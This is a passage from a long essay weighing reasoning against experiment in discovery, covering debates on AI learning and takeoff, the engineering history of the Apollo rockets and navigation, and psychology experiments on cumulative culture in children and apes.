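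It will do less well if some of its errors look right to it. Suppose that 2% of its first answers are wrong in a way that it cannot detect, so that it accepts them as often as it accepts sound ones:

| Round of training | Sound answers, if it can detect every kind of error | Sound answers, if some errors look right | Errors that look right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 46% | 9% |
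| 2 | 90% | 76% | 15% |
| 3 | 99% | 83% | 17% |

The obvious errors soon disappear in both cases, but the attractive ones multiply as fast as the sound answers. The ratio stays at the original five sound answers to each attractive error, so the program levels off at about 83% sound answers.

Byrnes's reply to Pope suggests that people can get past this ceiling by improving their judgement. People who spend years on mathematics develop a better sense of which ideas are plausible and important, even if nobody gives them the answers. One of Byrnes's examples is Alexander Grothendieck, who felt like a "dumb ox" beside quicker colleagues but later rebuilt the foundations of a large part of modern mathematics.

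Byrnes says less about how judgement improves. At least in mathematics, it can improve when someone finds a contradiction. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. The rules that allowed such a set had seemed entirely natural, but Russell showed by thought alone that mathematicians had to give something up.

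Few other subjects expose errors as cleanly as mathematics. Byrnes imagines a cynic who points out that fields without clear outside checks, such as moral philosophy, economics and military strategy, are in a mess. Armies abandon old strategies after catastrophic defeats, and markets get rid of bad businesses through bankruptcy. Byrnes finds a "kernel of truth" in this but considers it much too strong. A reader of the essay added the example of religion, where the best predictor of people's beliefs is the religion they were born into, so discernment can't have much influence on what they believe. Two economists can each be consistent for decades and still disagree. Mathematics is good evidence that discernment can work, but Byrnes's claim that it works in any domain needs support from fields where errors are harder to expose.

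### A message in the stars

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much a mind with excellent discernment could learn from very little data. In the story's world, the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. Each change gives one binary digit, or bit, depending on whether the star brightens or dims. The changes stop after a month and a half, when 4,194,304 bits have arrived. The pattern roughly repeats every 16,384 bits, which suggests a grid of 256 rows, each with 512 cells of 32 bits.

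Years later two theories remain: the grid is either a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to fixed rules. A theory can easily fit data its inventors have already seen, so people show bright students only the first 32 rows and ask them to predict the remaining 224. When a second grid arrives after ten years, its first 128 bits are enough to rule out the leading automaton theories. From the third grid, people learn how the objects accelerate and have to make major revisions to their physics, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

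Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He argues that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple. (Three frames are the fewest that can show acceleration, since one gives a position and two give a speed.) He accepts that a single bit cannot, on average, eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But that limit is generous, since twenty ideal bits could single out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones.

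The story is a good answer to anyone who assumes that any mind would need as much data as we did. It is weaker as a claim about how much thought can establish. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity and Newton's theory differ by roughly one part in a billion, or about a nanometre over a one-metre fall, which is far too little for a webcam to show. Yudkowsky says only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity, perhaps without preferring it to Newton's theory. To choose between them, it would need something like the measurements of Mercury's orbit that physicists used.

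The people in the story also have a great deal of accumulated knowledge, including vector spaces, projections and codes, and a whole civilisation works on each grid for ten years. Even so, they do not fully know the aliens' physics until they get into the aliens' computer network and read its reports of experiments. Because this is fiction, Yudkowsky could also decide that the message had a simple explanation and that the physicists would find it.

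### What has to be measured

The opposing view is that most practical problems require new observations, however clever the person thinking about them. According to *Limits to Learning*, the Moon engineers succeeded partly because they had the money to keep failing until they had enough data. A program can learn Go by playing against itself because people designed the game and can simulate it perfectly, but nobody can simulate the rest of the world that well.

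Consider how much tension a sheet of glass can withstand before it breaks. A calculation from the strength of its atomic bonds gives several thousand megapascals, but ordinary glass breaks at a small fraction of that. In the early 1920s the British engineer Alan Griffith explained the difference by the tiny cracks in its surface. Roughly,

strength = √(2Eγ / πa)

where E is the stiffness of the glass, γ is the energy needed to create new surface, and a is the depth of the deepest crack. With typical values for glass, a crack one micrometre deep gives a strength of about 210 megapascals. If the crack is 100 micrometres deep, the strength falls to about 21.

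An engineer can't work out by thought alone how deep the cracks are in a particular sheet of glass, because that depends on who has handled it and what has scratched it. Someone has to inspect the glass or break some samples. But the engineer knows from the formula to look for cracks, so one careful inspection can replace breaking many samples. Byrnes describes experiments as the fuel of discovery and discernment as its engine and steering wheel. That seems right here, though discernment can't produce discoveries without experiments.

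The balance between thinking and testing affects how much a better mind could speed up a project. Suppose a project takes ten years, two of thinking and eight of testing. A mind that thought instantly but ran the same tests would still need eight years. If it also chose its tests so well that it needed only a quarter of them, it would finish in two. Pope expects the tests to remain a bottleneck, whereas Byrnes expects good judgement to make many of them unnecessary. The answer probably varies widely between fields.

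*Limits to Learning* asks whether the reader would rather have the next fifty years of research papers today or an IQ of 200. Choosing the papers wouldn't show that data matters more than intelligence, because they would contain fifty years of other people's thinking as well as their measurements. The essay also cites scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a language model's performance improves as developers enlarge the model or give it more text. According to these laws, enlarging the model without adding text eventually brings little benefit. But the laws describe particular ways of training, and a method that learned more from each page could follow a different curve.

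### Content and architecture

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated with Yudkowsky whether a single AI project might suddenly leave the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. Hanson used *architecture* to mean a system's most important and least modular features, and *content* to mean its many small modular ones, including anything that helps it direct its attention well. He thought that AIs would improve mainly by accumulating content, which developers could share, so the whole industry would advance together. One project would need a rapid series of deep insights into architecture to pull ahead. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, and Hanson thought even that was nowhere near enough.

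Hanson's favourite example was Cyc, a project led by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat to write down common-sense knowledge by hand in a form that a computer could use. Lenat believed that AIs learned slowly because they had so little knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge about the real world, and proposed replacing all its English words with random symbols to see what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well after such a change, but "Paris is the capital of France" would become meaningless. Hanson answered that nobody could hold a conversation after that, so people would fail the test too.

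Yudkowsky also asked whether a baby wasn't an example of the right architecture receiving raw data. Hanson replied that it partly was, but that babies are also born with a tendency to notice certain patterns, and their parents direct their attention and tell them a lot. He argued that an AI would likewise have to inherit large parts of what humans had built up.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of their predictions, sides with Yudkowsky on Cyc but calls the general question about human content unsettled. AlphaGo Zero favours Yudkowsky, since it reached superhuman strength at Go without studying any human games, but language models favour Hanson, since they learned from a large share of everything people have written. Cyc's failure also suggests why neither human content nor a good learning method was enough alone. Cyc had millions of facts but no good way to learn from ordinary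 text, whereas language models had such a method and could use far more of what people had written. Hanson was largely right that the breadth of today's AI would come from human content, but wrong about how to get that content into the machine.

Levy argues that even AIs as intelligent as we are would need a cumulative culture of their own. They could read everything we have written, but the world would keep changing, so they would have to keep accumulating knowledge. Some human knowledge may not be in books, if skills consist partly of things that people can do but cannot put into words. Levy also thinks that groups can be better judges than individuals. People look for evidence for their own theories and against those of their rivals, so somebody tries to refute each theory. An AI without this bias might be worse at science when working with others.

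Levy sees no obstacle to AIs developing such a culture, and hopes they would keep humans around as a source of different opinions. That hope is the weakest part of the paper, because AIs might get enough disagreement by training some AIs differently, and Levy concedes that they might be able to simulate diversity. Levy does not claim that the paper is decisive, and calls for detailed modelling.

### Can language models do it?

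In early 2025 Byrnes wrote that publicly available AI models did not have all three ingredients of progress to any significant degree. Chatbots could often tell whether an idea made sense, and sometimes corrected themselves mid-answer, but they couldn't make those corrections permanent. A person who realises a belief is wrong drops it for good, and scientists remove refuted ideas from the next edition of the textbook. A model could accumulate new ideas only in its context window, the text it can consult at one time, or when its developers retrained it. Even if mathematicians used AI to prove a famous open conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis, that wouldn't tell us whether AI systems could keep building on their own discoveries for decades.

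In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes imagines a data centre full of AI geniuses, sealed off from the world for the equivalent of a hundred years. He would expect real geniuses to emerge with entirely new sciences, but doubts that language models could do this if their parameters stayed frozen, however much text they could consult. In the comments, he suggests a smaller test, in which a model is trained on text without linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) or anything that depends on it. The model then gets linear algebra textbooks in its context window and has to answer hard questions that the books don't answer.

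Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. Each concept in the books depends on others that are also new to the model, which has only a fixed number of processing steps to work them out before it produces the next word. A human student changes while reading, so a sentence that was gibberish in the first week is clear by the tenth. One commenter agreed that current models would fail, but argued that future ones could learn to write themselves explanations that made the next step easier. Byrnes replied that such notes only make the textbook longer. Another commenter pointed to new methods that quickly turn a document into changes to a model's parameters, but Byrnes doubts that these are the kind of learning people do.

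Nobody had run the linear algebra test at the time of this exchange, and more argument won't reveal its result. We also need engineering records and experiments, rather than argument, to learn how much of a Moon rocket came from calculation and how much from testing, and whether people who think about a subject for years without outside checks become better judges of it or only more confident.

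## How the engineers of spaceflight solved their problems

A rocket has to gain about 9.4 km/s to reach low Earth orbit. About 7.8 km/s of this is orbital speed, and the rest makes up for losses to gravity and air resistance during the climb. Anyone who knows Newton's laws and a little calculus can work out how much propellant that needs.

### The rocket equation

Imagine a rocket of mass m drifting in empty space, and someone drifting alongside it at the same speed. From that person's point of view the rocket has no momentum. It then throws a small mass of gas, dm, out of its tail at the exhaust speed u, and gains a small speed dv in the other direction. The total momentum must stay at zero, so the two changes balance:

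m × dv = u × dm

(Strictly, the rocket is now lighter by dm, but this matters less and less as the puffs of gas get smaller.) Dividing by m gives dv = u × dm/m. At an exhaust speed of 3.0 km/s, a rocket that throws out 1% of its mass gains 1% of 3.0 km/s, or 30 m/s. The next 1% is a little less gas, because the rocket is lighter, but it adds the same 30 m/s. Calculus adds up all the puffs, with ln standing for the natural logarithm:

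change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

This rocket gains about 2.1 km/s each time it halves its mass. Reaching 9.4 km/s takes four and a half halvings, so it must start about 23 times as heavy as it finishes. At an exhaust speed of 4.4 km/s, close to the maximum for liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, the ratio falls to about 8.5.

A mass ratio of 23 leaves only 4.4% of the launch mass for everything except propellant. If the tanks and engines weigh 8% as much as the propellant, they make up 7.7% of the launch mass, so the rocket cannot reach orbit even without cargo. A two-stage rocket can split the job, with each stage supplying 4.7 km/s, and drop the lower stage when it is empty. Each stage then needs a mass ratio of only 4.8 and can carry 14.5% of its starting mass as payload. The lower stage's payload is the whole upper stage, so 14.5% of 14.5%, or 2.1% of the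 launch mass, reaches orbit.

Fireworks makers were drawing multistage rockets by the seventeenth century. The equation let designers calculate how much they would gain from using several stages. But engineers get numbers like the 3.0 km/s and the 8% by building engines and tanks and measuring them, not from the equation.

### Four derivations

William Moore, who taught mathematics at the Royal Military Academy in Woolwich, published a version of the rocket equation some ninety years before anyone used it to plan a journey into space. He wrote in the preface to *A Treatise on the Motion of Rockets* (1813) that a prize question from the Academy of Copenhagen had led him to the subject in 1810. According to the encyclopedia entry *Moore, William*, he never entered. Johnson (1995) searched the registers of Oxford and Cambridge without finding him, and supposes that he was largely self-taught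 (*Contents and Commentary on William Moore's A Treatise on the Motion of Rockets*). Moore used fluxions, Newton's form of calculus, and did no experiments of his own, taking the force of burning gunpowder from the work of Benjamin Robins and Charles Hutton.

In Moore's worked example, a rocket with 10 pounds of powder in an 18-pound case reaches 2,897 feet per second, or about 0.9 km/s, which sounds reasonable. Repeating the calculation with the figures that Johnson gives suggests that Moore took the gas pressure per square inch but the rocket's width in feet, which made the thrust 144 times too small. With consistent units, the rocket would have reached an absurd 130 km/s, so the pressure he assumed must also have been far too high, and the two errors offset each other. Measuring the thrust of one rocket with a spring balance would have revealed both.

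Moore also treated thrust as a force to look up, so the exhaust speed did not appear in his formula. It does appear in an exercise that the Victorian mathematician William Besant included in a textbook, in which the student has to find the greatest speed of a rocket that throws out its mass at a steady rate.

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky lost most of his hearing to scarlet fever at about age ten and soon left school. He spent three years of his teens reading mathematics and physics in a Moscow library, and later worked as a provincial schoolteacher. He derived the rocket equation in 1897 and published it in 1903, in an article that proposed reaching space with liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen.

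Robert Goddard had the most conventional training, with a doctorate in physics from Clark University. His 1919 report combined the theory with measurements. The gas from an ordinary ship's rocket came out at about 300 m/s. Goddard used a better powder and a flared nozzle of the kind Gustaf de Laval had invented for steam turbines, and got nearly 2,400 m/s. At 300 m/s a rocket would need a mass ratio of about 40 trillion to reach orbit, and at 2,400 m/s it would need a ratio of 50. The theory explained why exhaust speed mattered so much, but Goddard had to measure the speed a nozzle would give.

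Hermann Oberth, from Transylvania, first studied medicine and switched to physics after the First World War. The University of Heidelberg rejected his dissertation on rockets, so he published it as a book in 1923. By then he had asked Goddard for a copy of the 1919 report, but he had done much of his own work before that.

All four men had learned calculus and Newton's laws from books or teachers, and deriving the formula from these takes only a few lines. The necessary knowledge was widely available, as it was for many other independent discoveries. Besant's students could presumably derive the formula too. Tsiolkovsky, unlike them, noticed that this ordinary mechanics exercise showed how a rocket with the right propellants could leave Earth.

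### From Oberth's book to the Saturn V

Wernher von Braun came across Oberth's book as a schoolboy. He later said that he couldn't follow the mathematics, so he started working at the subject, which he had been doing badly in. In 1930 he helped Oberth with engine tests in Berlin, and two years later he began working on liquid-fuel rockets for the German army. He led the development of the V-2, which first flew successfully in October 1942. Thousands of concentration camp prisoners died in the tunnels where they were forced to build it.

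A V-2 weighed about 12.8 tonnes at launch and 4 tonnes once its propellant ran out, a mass ratio of 3.2, far below 23. Oberth's book contained the equation and the case for liquid propellants, but von Braun's engineers needed another decade and many explosions to learn how to keep an engine from melting and a rocket from toppling. They struggled to design a large injector, the part that sprays propellant into the combustion chamber, so they gave the V-2 eighteen copies of a small one.

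In 1945 the US Army shipped home the parts for about a hundred V-2s and many tonnes of documents. It also recruited von Braun and more than a hundred of his colleagues, partly to keep them from the Soviet Union. They were the only people in the world who had built and flown large liquid-fuel rockets, and much of what they knew was not in the documents. *Stages to Saturn* (Bilstein, 1980) describes how heavily American missile builders relied on German experience. They started from V-2 data on handling very cold propellants because they had nothing else to consider. Goddard had flown a rocket on liquid oxygen in 1926, but they seem to have overlooked his work or found it unsuited to rockets of that size.

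In a LessWrong comment, 1a3orn used this episode to argue that experience with rockets counted for more than general ability. The Soviet record suggests the argument is too strong. The Soviet Union also captured V-2s and took German engineers home, but it kept them apart from its own designers and had sent most of them back by the mid-1950s. Sergei Korolev's team launched the first satellite without them in 1957, ahead of the Americans. The Germans probably saved the United States several years, but a country could apparently do without them, at least if it had able engineers of its own and a working V-2 to copy.

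Von Braun's group later became the core of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the Saturn V, the three-stage rocket that sent astronauts to the Moon. Its lowest stage burned kerosene and the upper two burned liquid hydrogen.

### The F-1 engine

Five F-1 engines, made by Rocketdyne, lifted the Saturn V off the ground, and each burned about 2.6 tonnes of propellant a second. NASA wanted the F-1 to use kerosene, liquid oxygen and proven types of component, and an executive at Rocketdyne's parent company called it "a big dumb engine". But it had to produce eight times the thrust of the H-1, an engine Rocketdyne was developing for smaller Saturn rockets.

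The F-1 was therefore a familiar kind of machine, but its new size was enough to make the old designs fail. Its injector sprayed propellant through about 6,300 holes in a copper face one metre across. If the pressure rises at one spot in front of such a face, the propellant there may burn faster and raise the pressure further. A pressure wave can then run around the chamber some 500 times a second, which engineers call combustion instability. *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) reports that the instability began spontaneously in 20 of 44 early tests, with pressure swings larger than the average pressure in the chamber. On 28 June 1962 it destroyed a complete engine. According to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*, ten more such episodes followed, and two of them also destroyed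 the engine.

People had been studying combustion instability for ten years by then, but nobody had a theory designers could use. Von Braun told his superiors in November 1962 that the industry had to take "almost a completely empirical approach" to injectors, and that a cure for one engine usually did not work on the next.

Rocketdyne set up a programme called Project First that October. According to Rocketdyne's *History* of the project, the team first reviewed every part of the F-1's past, the records of four earlier engines and the scientific literature, and consulted specialists from Princeton, Purdue, Berkeley and elsewhere. They listed 18 possible causes, including bends in the flow through the pipes, gas pockets, the shape of the chamber and the temperature of its walls. The list included the spacing of the holes in the injector but not their size, which later proved very important.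 The team also tried to explain the oscillations as sound waves in the chamber, but the theory did not fit the data.

Rocketdyne then ran about 3,200 full-scale tests to develop the F-1, some 2,000 of them in Project First. Waiting for instability to start by itself would have taken even more tests. An engine that became unstable once in 50 firings on average would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 150 firings without trouble. So the engineers set off a small bomb inside the running engine and measured how long the disturbance took to die away. The standard charge held 13.5 grains of powder, less than a gram, but it changed the local pressure by an amount about equal to the chamber pressure.

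Oefelein and Yang give these results for injectors with baffles, the copper walls that divided the face into compartments:

| Injector | Time for the disturbance to die away |
|---|---|
| Fuel holes of 4.04 mm | Did not die away |
| Fuel holes of 7.14 mm | 420 ms on average |
| Fuel holes of 8.89 mm | 200 ms on average |
| A later design, oxygen jets beside the baffles in their old position | About 60 ms |
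| The later design, those jets tilted away from the baffles | Less than 13 ms |

Theory helped the engineers choose what to test. Work at Princeton suggested that the waves drew energy from propellant burning close to the injector face. Wider holes made the fuel come out more slowly and in larger drops, so it burned further down the chamber. The team had 14 injection patterns and 15 arrangements of baffles, which allowed 210 combinations, but it devoted over 90% of Project First's tests to versions of one pattern with one arrangement. Theory was only a rough guide, however. Widening the holes did not help an injector without baffles, and the engineers found no consistent link between the number of baffle compartments and how quickly a disturbance died away.

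Part of the engineers' work was to stabilise the F-1 engine without reducing its performance too much. A ring around the edge of the injector had stabilised the earlier E-1, and on the F-1 it stopped disturbances within 20 ms. But it also made the exhaust about 8% slower than the engine's specification allowed. The final injector stopped disturbances within the required 45 ms, and the F-1 qualified for flights with astronauts in September 1966. A year later, Rocketdyne's William Brennan told an engineering society that the causes of the instability were "still not completely understood".

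The engineers got the engine to work without fully understanding why it worked. No one in 1962 could have calculated how thousands of colliding jets of kerosene and oxygen would burn, and an AI with the same books and computers would have needed to test engines too. Better judgement might have made some of the tests unnecessary, but the record does not show how many.

### Navigation

Astronauts on their way to the Moon have to estimate their position. They can predict it from where they were and how fast they were going, and they can take measurements, such as the angle between a star and the edge of the Moon. Both the prediction and the measurements contain errors.

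Astronomers had known how to combine imperfect observations since the early nineteenth century, when Carl Friedrich Gauss used the method of least squares on the orbits of planets. In the 1940s Norbert Wiener of MIT developed a filter for separating signals from noise, but the mathematics writer Cipra describes the engineers who had to use it as "limping along". In March 1960 Rudolf Kalman published a better method. His filter combines each new measurement with the current prediction and then needs only the result, not the whole history of measurements, which is a great advantage on a spacecraft with a tiny computer.

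Suppose the prediction puts a spacecraft 110 km above the Moon, with a typical error of 3 km, while a measurement puts it at 105 km, with a typical error of 4 km. The filter weights each in proportion to one over the square of its typical error. The prediction gets 64% of the weight and the measurement 36%, so the new estimate is 108.2 km. Its typical error is 2.4 km, smaller than either of the original errors. The computer then uses the laws of motion to carry this estimate forward to the time of the next measurement.

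Kalman's mathematics applied to systems in which effects are proportional to their causes, but gravity does not weaken in proportion to distance. If a spacecraft moves 1% further from the centre of the Moon, the Moon's pull on it becomes 2% weaker. If the pull kept falling at that rate, it would disappear at a distance 50% greater, but it is 56% weaker there. Stanley Schmidt, who led a branch at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, got around this by applying the filter only to the small difference between the spacecraft's actual path and the best current estimate of it. Proportion is a good approximation for such small differences, and he recalculated the approximation as the estimate improved.

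*Honoring a legacy algorithm* (Song, 2016) reports that Schmidt had trouble understanding Kalman's paper but believed it would solve his problem. Other electrical engineers had rejected Kalman's work, according to SpaceRef, but Schmidt's team had a practical version of the Kalman filter by the following summer. *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool for Aerospace and Industry* (McGee and Schmidt, 1985) describes this as the first publicly known application of the filter. A version flew on Apollo 11, although most navigation between the Earth and the Moon relied on radio tracking from Earth.

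Nearly everything in Schmidt's solution was already in print. Kalman's paper was new, but astronomers had been calculating small corrections to orbits for generations. Schmidt saw that the two could be combined, and he persisted with a paper that others had put aside. Testing mattered much less here than for the F-1, though somebody still had to measure how accurately a person could sight a star. An AI that had read the journals of 1960 could in principle have made the same connection without new experiments. But it would have had to recognise a good idea that most experts did not value, without help from their published opinions.

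### Lunar orbit rendezvous

In January 1961 NASA was considering three ways to get to the Moon. In direct ascent, a huge new rocket called Nova would send a ship straight to the Moon, where the whole ship would land and take off again. In Earth orbit rendezvous, two smaller rockets would launch the ship in parts, which would meet near the Earth before setting off, and the whole ship would still land on the Moon. In lunar orbit rendezvous, the main ship would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down, and the lander's upper half would come back and dock with it.

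The rocket equation explains the appeal of a small lander. Descending from lunar orbit to the surface takes a velocity change of roughly 1.9 km/s, and so does returning to orbit. At an exhaust speed of 3.0 km/s, the round trip needs a mass ratio of about 3.5, so each tonne that makes the trip needs another 2.5 tonnes of propellant. The heat shield and the fuel for the journey home can stay in orbit because they aren't needed on the Moon. Saving this mass mattered because a Saturn V weighed more than sixty tonnes on the launch pad for each tonne it sent to the Moon.

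The idea of leaving part of the ship in lunar orbit was in print long before anyone at NASA had it. Hansen (1995), in *Enchanted Rendezvous*, traces it to Yuri Kondratyuk in Russia in 1916 and H. E. Ross in Britain in 1948. William Michael had apparently heard of neither when he worked on the idea at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia around the start of 1960. He and his colleagues were aeronautical engineers who knew nothing about orbits. They taught themselves from the only helpful book they could find in the Langley library, a 1914 introduction to celestial mechanics, which was still useful because the mathematics of orbits had not changed. With calculations that were not difficult, Michael found that the idea could halve the weight of the mission.

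On the morning Michael showed colleagues the result, visitors from the Vought company presented much the same plan, with a separate landing module already worked out. Their leader had been to Langley several times before, and Hansen doubts anyone will ever know whether he picked up the idea there.

John Houbolt, a Langley specialist in aircraft structures, had taught himself orbital mechanics. He became the plan's most persistent advocate after estimating that it would cut the weight to launch from Earth by a factor of 2 to 2.5. When he presented this at NASA headquarters in December 1960, the spacecraft designer Max Faget stood up and said, "His figures lie." Faget's objection was reasonable, and von Braun shared it at first. Two craft need two cabins, two guidance systems and two electrical supplies, and the duplicate equipment might weigh more than the plan saved. The thought of a crew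 stranded in lunar orbit, where nobody could rescue them, also horrified many people at NASA. Houbolt replied that the other plans were at least as dangerous and that a lander could serve as a lifeboat, as one did on Apollo 13 in 1970.

The argument about weight depended on machines that did not yet exist, so the rocket equation could not settle it. One of Langley's sketches showed a lander of 2,500 pounds, just over a tonne, with an astronaut standing on an open platform. The lander NASA built weighed about 15 tonnes. The critics were right that the lander would get heavier, but the mission still fitted on a single Saturn V.

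According to The Space Review's *Do we want to get to the Moon or not?*, Houbolt completed a long report in favour of the plan on 31 October 1961, then bypassed his superiors by writing to one of NASA's top managers. Von Braun changed his mind and backed the plan in June 1962, and NASA chose lunar orbit rendezvous that July. It is not clear how much Houbolt influenced these decisions. Robert Gilruth, who led the group designing the spacecraft, later recalled favouring the plan from the beginning, but Houbolt disputed this. Hansen quotes a September 1961 letter in which Gilruth called rendezvous schemes a possible "crutch" for people who wanted to avoid developing Nova.

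At the time of the decision, no two spacecraft had met in orbit. NASA first achieved this in December 1965, during the Gemini programme. On a flight that June, James McDivitt had tried to approach a spent rocket stage by pointing his craft at it and firing the thrusters, as a pilot might approach another aircraft. This failed because extra speed lifts a craft into a higher orbit, where it falls behind. Physicists had long understood this effect, but astronauts needed training and practice to apply that knowledge.

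NASA therefore based one of the programme's most important decisions on calculation and judgement, and tested it afterwards. The decision is good evidence that people can reason correctly about something nobody has done before. But engineers with similar training looked at the same figures and disagreed for a year and a half, so good judgement took time and was not widely shared.

### What one case can show

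These records show where the parts of each solution came from. They do not show whether equally able engineers would have succeeded if they had inherited neither calculus nor the V-2, or whether mediocre engineers would have succeeded with all the knowledge available. Almost everyone who worked on the hard problems of Apollo had both unusual talent and a great deal of inherited knowledge, so we cannot tell from the history of Apollo how much each contributed.

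Moore is perhaps the closest example of an able person without the later knowledge. He calculated the speed at which a body would leave the Earth for good as about 12 km/s, which was only some 7% too high, but he got no closer to space. However, he also lacked liquid oxygen, light alloys, computers and a government willing to employ 400,000 people, so his case does not show what difference the later knowledge alone would have made.

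The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, is a closer comparison. Its designers were highly capable and had access to much the same science as the Americans. They gave the first stage thirty medium-sized engines instead of a few huge ones, and never fired the complete stage on the ground before a launch. The N1 flew four times between 1969 and 1972 and failed each time. This suggests that talent and written knowledge were not enough without tests, which is also the lesson of the F-1. But the Soviet programme also had less money than the American one and more rivalry between its design bureaus, and its chief designer, Korolev, died in 1966. Any one of these might have been enough to lose the race.

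To learn how much the books contributed, someone would have to give similar people different amounts of inherited knowledge and set them the same task. Comparing the 2,000 tests behind the F-1 with the one difficult paper behind Schmidt's filter would not show this, since Apollo needed both.

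## Laboratory experiments on copying and understanding

Psychologists can vary the knowledge people inherit in small experiments, though nobody can raise one group of engineers with calculus and another without it. They compare children with apes, who learn far less from one another. They also give volunteers the same problem in turn and control what each one passes on to the next.

### Children and apes

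In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same battery of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick as a tool. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and getting a reward out of a tube by copying a demonstration. Children and chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical trials right, and orangutans got 59%. On the social tasks the children got 74% right and the apes about half that.

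*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that Herrmann's team argued that the results do not support general intelligence as the explanation. A species with greater general intelligence should have done better on every task. A child who is no better than a chimpanzee with objects, but much better at learning from people, can overtake the chimpanzee by learning what other people know about objects.

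The main objection is that the children had already spent more than two years in a human culture, with adults who showed them things, named them and corrected mistakes. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses the hypothesis that this starts very early. Human babies cannot move around by themselves for many months, so they watch the people who look after them, while a young chimpanzee goes off to explore. If those months produce the social skills, Herrmann's tests partly measured upbringing. Human experimenters also ran all the tests, so only the children were dealing with their own species. (Tests that compare children with language models have a similar problem, since both have absorbed a lot of human culture beforehand.)

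The tie between toddlers and chimpanzees on physical tasks is also weaker evidence than it seems. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and a ten-year-old child would have done far better than a toddler. That later lead over the chimpanzees might come from a better brain or from eight more years of teaching, and we can't tell which from these tests. Ravens have since matched great apes on a similar set of tests, which suggests that such simple tasks leave out much of what matters for building a rocket.

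In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues tested whether groups could build up a solution in steps. Their puzzle box had three stages. Sliding a door released a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. After 30 hours with the box, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. No capuchin monkey reached it in 53 hours. Children of three and four had two and a half hours, and in five of their eight groups at least two children reached the third stage. According to *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, the children often imitated and taught one another and shared their rewards, which the researchers did not see in the other species.

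One chimpanzee solved the whole box, so the problem was not entirely beyond chimpanzees, but the solution didn't spread. People therefore cite the experiment as evidence that humans owe their success to learning from others. But children who go to nursery have seen many boxes and many demonstrations, and children who were quick to solve the puzzle may also have been more talkative and generous. The chimpanzees may also have been partly stuck in their habits. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, researchers trained chimpanzees to get food from a box in a laborious way, then let them watch a companion use a better method. Few switched while the old method still worked, but most did once it became much less efficient.

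Young children are not especially inventive either. Few think of bending a pipe cleaner into a hook to lift a small bucket out of a tube, but most can easily make the hook after watching someone else do it.

Learning from others and solving problems alone may also have evolved together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo orangutans of the Sumatran species, which is fairly sociable in the wild, with those of the Bornean species, which is more solitary. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems. The researchers had expected this because they theorized that selection for learning from others also improves individual learning. With only two species, the difference could easily have another cause. But if the theory is right, evidence that humans are exceptional at social learning doesn't count against their general learning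 ability.

### Chains of learners

In a transmission chain, volunteers work on a task one after another, each representing a generation. The experimenter decides whether each volunteer gives the next one a finished object, a demonstration, a set of instructions or nothing.

Caldwell and Millen (2008), in *Experimental models for testing hypotheses about cumulative cultural evolution*, asked people to make a paper aeroplane that flew as far as possible or a spaghetti tower that was as tall as possible. For the towers, they used ten chains of ten people, most of them undergraduates at the University of Stirling. People later in the chains made better aeroplanes and taller towers.

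This is improvement over generations, but it may not be cumulative culture, which has to exceed what one person could invent alone. Someone who spent an afternoon folding paper aeroplanes would get better at it too. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports an experiment in which people who built baskets alone also refined their designs over several attempts.

A chain doesn't guarantee improvement either. In *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect in an open-ended construction task*, children between four and a half and six built towers after seeing the towers of the previous two children. They did no better than children who had seen no towers. They may have needed to watch someone build, as the children with the puzzle box could watch others, but the two tasks are too different to be sure that this explains the result.

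### A wheel on a track

In the best-known chain experiment, Maxime Derex and three colleagues (2019) tested whether people need to understand a device to improve it. They built a wheel with a sliding weight on each of its four spokes and asked students in Lille to make it roll down a sloping one-metre track as fast as possible. Each weight had 12 positions, which allowed 12⁴ = 20,736 designs.

The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. The moment of inertia measures how hard the wheel is to start spinning, and is lowest when the weights are close to the axle. Placing the top and right-hand weights further out than the others shifts the centre of mass so that the wheel gets a better push at the start, but it also makes the wheel harder to spin.

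The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries and passed the last two designs, with their speeds, to the next student. On their last try, the first students in the chains averaged 124 metres an hour, or 29 seconds for the metre, and the fifth students averaged 146 metres an hour, or just under 25 seconds. The fastest possible wheel would have taken about 23 seconds, so the chains had made roughly 70% of the improvement still possible after the first student.

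After the five tries, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. Guessing among the three possible answers would get 3.3 right on average. The first students averaged 4.6 and the fifth 4.5, so the students' understanding of the wheels had not improved even though the wheels had.

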